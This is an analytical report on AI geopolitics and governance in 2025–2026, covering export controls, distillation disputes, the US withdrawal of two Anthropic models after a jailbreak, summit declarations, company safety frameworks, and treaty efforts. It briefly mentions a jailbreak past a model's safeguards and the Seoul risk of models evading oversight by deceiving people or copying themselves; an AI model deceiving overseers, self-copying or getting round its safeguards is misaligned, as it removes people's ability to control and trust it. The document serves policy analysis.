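The Chinese list, published on October 16, 2026, would add 40 technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them related to AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply when a company deploys abroad a model containing restricted technology, but not when foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simpler licences. DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore keep winning foreign customers. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the final list takes effect.

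The outright bans are narrower. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes bans on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. Most governments would want to keep such technology at home, so these bans are weak evidence of isolationism.

China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The list might look like retaliation because American agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models a month earlier, in September. But the timing gives the ministry's account some support, since Reuters had reported in July that Chinese authorities were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access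 to China's most advanced models. The September accusation cannot have prompted those discussions, though earlier American controls might have.

The accusation concerned distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. In a joint advisory, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, and that Chinese companies used resellers to hide who was using the models. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but describe the Chinese campaigns as malicious and "industrial-scale".

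American officials had already raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The article, by Reuters, draws on more than 300 Chinese documents. In one 2024 paper, Shanghai researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

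Borrowing also goes the other way. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. The two practices are not equivalent, because the Chinese companies published those models for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

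The Chinese reply is only a mild sign of norm erosion, because Beijing disputed whether distillation is stealing rather than claiming a right to steal. But the only existing rules on distillation are companies' terms of use, so the two governments have no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The United States has also begun to control models directly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and on June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on such systems. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model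 for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". This period comes before a limited early release, not before the public release, as some accounts describe it. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly gives officials no authority to create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for general use. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood the reason to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. It argued that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had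 an interest in saying so, and the department's letter gave no details against which to check the claim.

The department lifted the order on June 30. In return, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, share information about jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for joint research. OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a broad release.

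The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but its argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably treat a government request as an order. Still, the evidence covers only two companies over one summer, and the administration has kept the final framework secret. Conner (2026), who wrote the article, asks in a later Lawfare piece, *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it does little about the leading Chinese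 ones.

Domestic licensing is not isolationist in itself, because a state could not keep a treaty on frontier AI unless it could restrain its own companies. The June order showed that the American government can take a model off the market within about a day. But the order stopped people from using finished models and did nothing to slow the development of new ones. It was isolationist because it sorted users by nationality, treating a British safety researcher the same as a Chinese spy.

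### What early access does to other countries' trust

Early access lets one government know more than any other, for a time, about what a new model can do. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the directive took that access away days later, in June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's arrangement with an American company gave it little protection. The article argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis.

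China has more reason to worry. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. In any month when American defenders can use a model to repair their systems, American hackers can also use it to attack. Washington would struggle to reassure Beijing about the process because its threshold is classified.

Secrecy seems to do more damage here than government access itself. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under published legal powers. RUSI, a London defence think tank, expects the American approach to push other countries towards building their own AI or adopting Chinese open models. Some of its examples are too early to support that. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, four months before the directive. *Eight ways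 AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* (Brooking, deBlanc-Knowles et al., 2026) reports that many governments had announced "sovereign AI" projects in 2024 and 2025. The cut-off may have given these governments another reason to continue. A fair test would compare later spending by governments that lost access in June with spending by similar governments that never had it.

Early access can also benefit allies, as when American agencies told Britain about the cryptographic weaknesses through classified channels, but the United States chooses whom to tell and when.

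### Isolationism or blocs

A government that shares technology with chosen partners and denies it to others is building a bloc rather than isolating itself. The United States has done a good deal of this. A July 2025 White House order created a programme to export "full-stack" packages of American AI, with the stated aim of reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology. The United States also signed AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates that year, and in June 2026 G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. Not all of this is strategic, and in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

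Others are building their own supply of AI. Brooking and colleagues report that the European Commission has set aside billions of euros for large computing centres, and that the Chinese Communist Party is urging companies to replace Western AI with products from firms such as Alibaba and Huawei.

Rival blocs can still agree on a treaty. The superpowers led hostile alliances in the 1960s but wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and they worded it so that NATO's nuclear arrangements could continue. Negotiations might even be easier if Washington and Beijing could each speak for their partners. In the American partnerships so far, though, partners mostly buy technology on American terms instead of sharing common rules. Under the November rule, a Singaporean-owned data centre in Singapore needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American-owned data centre there can buy without a licence.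 Partners have some influence, since their protests preceded the decision to abandon the AI Diffusion Rule, but they have no formal say.

### Whether controls make an agreement harder or easier

A country that cannot count on buying chips has a strong reason to make its own. If China succeeds, a treaty that relied on tracking sales by Nvidia and TSMC would miss a growing share of the country's computing power. Yet China set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, seven years before the American controls. The controls have probably sped up that effort, but we can't tell by how much from the order of events.

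The autumn of 2025 offers better evidence for both sides. On September 29 the United States extended its export blacklists to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths. Controls that broad probably took longer than ten days to prepare, so the American rule may have affected their timing more than their content. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China also promised general licences that in effect removed some older mineral controls.

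The United States therefore won a concession for its export rule, but it was mostly the removal of a measure China had only just announced. Neither side conceded anything on AI safety. Washington could try for more, since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September 2026. But deBlanc-Knowles read Trump's decision to allow H200 sales as an endorsement of the view that the United States wins when other countries build on its technology. If that was the reason for the sales, the United States was not using the chips to bargain for restraint.

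The evidence that controls slow China down is somewhat better. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the figure is a company's worst-case forecast rather than a measurement. Measuring the effect would require estimating what Chinese developers would have built with as many chips as they wanted, while algorithms, domestic chips and the controls themselves kept changing.

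Gan's model of a pause gives a rough idea of how much chip controls could lengthen the response window. In its main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Halving the follower's compute slows its own research by about 30% and extends the catch-up time to about 14 months. Halving the rate at which it gains knowledge from the leader, through distillation or other means, extends it to about 15 months. On these assumptions, chip controls would add about two months, and preventing some of the copying could add more.

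Slowing one side could therefore help an agreement survive, especially since Gan finds that a pause cannot start if a follower six months behind has as much compute as the leader. But it might also make the agreement harder to reach. In Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model, the weaker state is harder to persuade, and controls that keep China behind would give it less reason to accept a freeze. Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, find that states compete less when they know they are far apart. The theory doesn't show which effect is larger.

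Controls also create records that inspectors might use. Under the January rule, published in the Federal Register, an independent laboratory must test every shipment to confirm what the chips can do, and applicants must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The November rule gives data-centre operators a reason to track how much computing power they supply to Chinese companies. But these records cover American chips in Chinese hands, and a treaty would need equally good records for American companies. The controls also reward smugglers and front companies for hiding chips, and inspectors would have to find every large hidden stock.

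## Summits, declarations and UN forums without binding force

The United States and China tightened their own controls in 2026 but kept signing joint texts on AI. In February both endorsed a declaration at a summit in New Delhi, along with about 90 other countries. It was the fourth summit in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. None of the four declarations is binding, but many of the same governments return to the subject every year or so, which makes the texts a rough measure of norm erosion. If governments are losing a shared expectation about dangerous AI, the signs should be looser wording, missing signatures or promises that nobody follows up.

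### From catastrophic harm to "security aspects"

In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology, and they included the risk that developers might fail to control their own systems. They promised to study the risks together, write national policies and meet again, but they did not define a dangerous model or set a limit on one. A smaller group went further in a side statement on testing models, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which names ten countries, the EU and several leading developers, but not China.

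Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul in May 2024. The drop from 28 signatory countries at Bletchley looks worse than it was because the leaders' session was a smaller meeting. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which the Australian Government also printed in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Of those 27 countries, 25 had been at Bletchley. China, Brazil and Ireland had also been there but did not sign the ministers' statement.

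The Seoul ministers wrote the most specific passage on danger in the summit series, describing two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

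No agreed thresholds followed. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, describe the Paris statement of February 2025 as dealing mainly with sustainability, human rights and inclusion. They counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in Delhi's. The Delhi text (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026) doesn't contain the word "risk" either, though it does say that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the Delhi declaration and never in the Bletchley one, although neither is binding.

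| Summit | Countries endorsing (plus the EU) | Strongest words on danger | What companies promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To work with some governments on testing | National safety institutes and a shared scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 leaders, 27 ministers | "Severe risks" from weapons and from evading oversight | Safety frameworks with thresholds | A network of institutes, but no government thresholds |
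| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | A few references to safety | The Seoul frameworks fell due | Britain and the US took "safety" out of their institutes' names |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 92 | None | Usage statistics and tests in more languages | A summit in Geneva in 2027 |

This change is partly due to the growing number of participating countries. Countries that buy AI rather than build it tend to worry more about getting access to it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before a 2026 UN meeting, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. India, as host in Delhi, set out to represent the concern with access and capacity.

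New members can't fully explain this change, though. At least 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries, which had warned of catastrophe, also endorsed the Delhi declaration, which left the warning out. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, this is at most an early sign of erosion, because none of these governments used the declaration to deny the danger or retract what they had signed in 2023.

### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

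The two governments that had done most to start the series both declined to sign in Paris, for opposing reasons. Britain complained that the statement did not clarify global governance or go far enough on AI's threat to national security. The American reasons have to be inferred from Vice President J. D. Vance's speech at the summit, in which he wanted the discussion to move to AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes his phrase "hand-wringing about safety". A count of signatures does not distinguish governments that find a text too weak from those that object to its whole purpose.

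Britain's explanation is hard to reconcile with its decision a year later to sign the Delhi declaration, which contains less on governance and very little on security. British officials may have thought the Delhi text too insubstantial to be worth refusing. Or they may have declined to sign in Paris to stay aligned with the United States, which did sign in Delhi. The public record doesn't establish the reason.

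The American signature in Delhi is easier to understand. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the summit that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI, but the Delhi declaration sets up nothing that could govern anyone. Brookings suggests that the signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That may be right, but signing required so little of Washington that it could also reflect indifference.

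### What companies did with their Seoul promises

Companies promised considerably more than governments at the Seoul summit, where governments promised little. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, undertook to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. The AGORA database of AI policy documents includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If it could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. This is the only undertaking from the four summits that specifies when anyone should stop.

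Many companies missed the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories that month and found that ten had not fully kept the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. Four more companies also joined. As of November 2025, eight of the twenty had still published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

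The other twelve had published frameworks, but not all of these resulted from the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks, and that the Seoul commitments drew on them. Of the seventeen companies that started without one, nine had published one by about 18 months after the summit, which is a fairly respectable result for a promise with no penalty.

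The frameworks' content is less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are much more demanding than the Seoul text, so the scores do not show what share of their promises companies kept. They also reflect what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. By the paper's calculation, a company that copied the best current practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall is due to companies' choices rather than missing science.

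Some of the findings bear directly on the Seoul commitments, in which the companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. Yet all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that nobody can measure, so a company whose threshold is "severe" risk can always decide that its new model falls just short of it.

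Companies have also taken promises back. In February 2025 xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but in the August version of its policy it says only that it may show them unredacted documents. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in the third version of its policy. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Stelling and colleagues mention Anthropic's revision as a change that came with an explanation. But the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high has no exception for when competitors carry on. In the models of an AI race, a company that holds back alone gets the worst payoff, so it isn't surprising that a company would want to drop that promise in particular. Several other companies measure their risks against what competitors have already released, so they could all lower their standards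 together without breaking their own rules.

No government or international body was responsible for checking any of this. The companies were to report on themselves, and outside researchers compared them. But the frameworks have since gained some legal weight in individual jurisdictions. California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, although it is not yet clear what would count as a violation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks for a framework.

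### Military AI: fewer signatures

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of meetings, Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in 2023. Its texts aren't binding either.

| Meeting | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

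The figures and signatories for the first two meetings come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at the Singapore think tank. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, China stayed out of the earlier texts, but the report treats the two meetings as one, and the RSIS account is more detailed. At A Coruña, in Spain, 85 countries attended but only 35 signed on the day. More signed later, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has reached 45, still at least a quarter fewer than in Seoul.

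High attendance with falling signatures would be expected if the norm were eroding, and the A Coruña text didn't ask for much. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. But some of the reluctance had little to do with AI. Delegates told Waldersee (*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026) that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements of any kind. The meeting took place within weeks of a quarrel over possible US annexation of Greenland. RSIS rejects another explanation, that the UN had drawn attention away by taking up military AI itself. The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI, and meant them to bring the same ideas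 to more countries.

An expert commission attached to the series had recommended a binding agreement that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The governments at A Coruña left it out. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. Yet the year before, in Lima, the United States and China had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers seem to object less to the principle than to other countries making it a rule for them.

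### What a count of signatures and words leaves out

At the general summits, signatures rose from 28 to 92 as the wording got weaker, while at the military meetings signatures fell. Some of the general summits' signatures were probably the result of asking for less, so the higher count alone doesn't show that the process was thriving.

Signatories also differ greatly in how much AI computing power they have. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. If every other country signed a declaration, it would cover about a tenth of that computing power. By this measure, Delhi was the strongest summit since Bletchley, because both the United States and China endorsed its declaration, and A Coruña was by far the weakest of the military meetings.

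Governments also work on AI safety between summits. The scientific report they commissioned at Bletchley came out again shortly before the Delhi summit, where its chair, Yoshua Bengio, presented it. The American testing centre still convenes the international network of institutes. It dropped the word "safety" from its name in June 2025, but in May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as it had with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Pre-release testing, the main practical idea of 2023, has therefore spread in the United States while references to safety were disappearing from the declarations. However, it is a national practice, and other governments have no right to see the results.

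A refusal to sign can also mislead. The United States did not sign the A Coruña text in February, but in November its Treasury secretary announced an understanding with China that humans should take part in military decisions. Whatever its practical value, that understanding suggests that the United States had not simply rejected the idea of human responsibility in February.

### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

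Each summit's host largely sets its subject, while the UN's two new bodies have a mandate from the General Assembly, which promised them in its 2024 Global Digital Compact.

The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, a three-year remit, and two chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its job is to assess evidence. Its first report, published in July 2026, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The chairs still declined to recommend policies, because they thought that would politicise the panel's work. Virginia Dignum and other researchers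 argued in Tech Policy Press that the report does not establish the panel's independence.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, after six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international forum on AI to include all 193 UN member states. Companies, researchers and campaigners also took part. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of governance and for controls on autonomous weapons, and proposed a pledge on children's safety. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

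Open opposition to a UN role has come mainly from the United States, whose government rejects global governance of AI in principle. It attended the Dialogue but sent a White House adviser rather than a minister, and her speech was about adoption and economic growth. China has supported a UN role while building an organisation of its own. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 signatories by the end of June. These groups will give countries that dislike what they hear at the UN an alternative, a
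 risk Klein and Patrick warned about.

Opinions of the Geneva meeting varied. At a private discussion that Brookings helped to run two weeks later, several participants viewed it positively on balance, and some thought it was the first real opportunity for poorer countries to influence AI governance. Others found the debate abstract. Brooking and colleagues had forecast in January that the Dialogue would make AI governance "global in form but geopolitical in substance". The forecast fits so far, though one meeting is limited evidence. The Dialogue's mandate currently provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel will continue beyond it.

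### Three proposals in November 2026

In November 2026 some governments began to address the dangers of AI in their declarations again. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

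Compared with the Delhi declaration, the Paris Call has a narrower subject, firmer promises and very few participating countries. The companies make up for some of the missing governments, since OpenAI and Anthropic can promise outside testing whether or not the US government supports the text. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when such testing is needed, and the Seoul frameworks show how companies tend to use such discretion.

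On November 23, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). His term ends in December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Independent oversight is the part the American government is least likely to accept.

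Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the third proposal a week later. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States and China both belong to it, but it works by consensus, so either could insist on a text as mild as the one in Delhi.

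### Do voluntary forums lead anywhere?

Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, calls these meetings "summit pageantry" and argues that symbolic declarations distract from the need for enforceable rules. Four months before the Paris summit, she predicted that it would push safety aside in favour of economic growth, and she was largely right. She still thinks that voluntary commitments matter in the early stages of regulating a technology, and that summits could be a starting point for binding agreements.

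The more hopeful account is that governments need shared facts and working habits before they can negotiate. The treaties that followed Chernobyl are a precedent, since voluntary guidelines came first. The AI forums have produced shared facts in the form of two international scientific assessments. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that both identify similar risks and similar gaps in how developers measure them. The summits also helped spread company frameworks, which lawmakers in California and the EU then used. A voluntary promise can evidently become law within three years, but so far this has happened only within jurisdictions that could legislate on their own, not between countries.

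The claim that summits divert effort from stronger agreements is harder to support. With the United States opposed to any global governance of AI, nothing suggests that diplomats would otherwise be negotiating such agreements. The best evidence for the claim comes from Britain. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). If the Manchester Compact, a voluntary text, takes years or comes to nothing, waiting for it will have delayed a binding law.

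That the forums hide decline seems to me too strong as a general charge, but it describes one episode well.

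## Attempts at binding law in Europe and on autonomous weapons

Some governments wanted binding law as well as declarations. The Council of Europe wrote a treaty on AI and human rights, many states pressed for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the European Union passed a law that applies to any company selling AI in its market. These efforts show what governments give up to get others to accept a legal duty, though none of them limits how capable an AI system may become.

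### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature on September 5, 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), the convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention lists principles such as transparency, accountability, privacy and equality. It also requires procedures that let people whose rights an AI system significantly affects find out enough to challenge the result. Governments must assess risks and consider whether some uses need a ban, but the convention itself bans nothing. It lets each party adjust its measures to the severity and likelihood of harm, so two countries could comply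 while doing very different things.

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces the three declarations made so far. Norway will apply the duties to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

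The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Most research on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, so a company could normally train a frontier model without the convention applying.

During the negotiations, the United States pressed for a treaty that let each state decide whether to cover companies, while the European Commission wanted companies covered. The compromise and the security exemption made it easier for the United States to sign, and Britain, Canada, Israel and Japan have signed too. Because of these two concessions, the convention does little to constrain the companies and armed forces that use the most capable systems.

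Oversight is light. Each party sets up a national supervisor and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It then takes at least three months to enter into force. In late October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU in May. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three members still have to ratify, and all 15 members that have signed individually are outside the EU. Even if enough ratifications had followed in November, the convention could not have entered into force by December 2026 because of the three-month wait.

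The concessions have therefore produced signatures but hardly any legal commitments. A Council of Europe leaflet lists all the G7 countries as signatories, but France, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU, and the other four have not ratified. When the EU signed in 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews. So far only the EU has ratified, and its AI Act was already stricter than the treaty.

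### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The UN defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. The CCW is a short framework with five protocols, each covering one type of weapon. One protocol, adopted in 1995, banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used widely.

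The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28%. If a stricter text raised each party's chance of objecting to 3%, that would fall to 2%. This calculation is simplified, since real objections aren't independent and small states seldom block alone, but a stricter text does give each party more reason to object.

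From 2023 an expert group worked on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's review conference in Geneva that November was to decide the next step. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol.

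Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the changes of wording are easy to follow:

| Stage | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely restating existing law |
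| Later that night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The conference adopted the last version on November 21. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether it becomes a binding protocol. That decision also needs consensus, so the same states can block it again.

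Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and Løvold reports that it would not accept the word "negotiate". The United States preferred voluntary norms. Israel also opposed the proposal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia kept objecting to the end, so it is unclear whether the United States would have blocked a treaty mandate alone. The conference ended a day after Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, so the US government seems more willing to state a principle of human involvement to one rival than to accept it as law.

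Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". That description has some merit, because the group's earlier task was to list elements of an instrument and its new one is to draft the instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But states missed the 2026 deadline that Guterres had set for starting treaty negotiations.

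### Going around the objectors

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to SGI's *Adoption of UN Resolution Marks a Historic Milestone Toward New International Law* (2024). A second passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) called a record. More states took part in the second vote, but the share in favour was about 90% both times.

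Votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee have been just as steady, with 164 in favour in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The figure for 2026, 163, comes from the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but against the one in 2025. Russia opposed all three. It announced its first "no" in committee, according to the United Nations record, and Computer Weekly listed Belarus, India and Mali among the others voting against.

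The resolutions asked for little. The 2024 resolution arranged talks in New York for all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the next resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Far fewer states back a treaty; during the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

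Those states could write a treaty without the others, as supporters of a landmine ban did. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on mines but could not agree to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, but members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has nearly disappeared.

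The treaty's weakness became clear in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave it because of the threat from Russia. A ban may hold for decades among states that feel safe, then fail where a well-armed neighbour never accepted it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States could run into this problem much sooner, because armies are already finding uses for such weapons. Such a treaty might still make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

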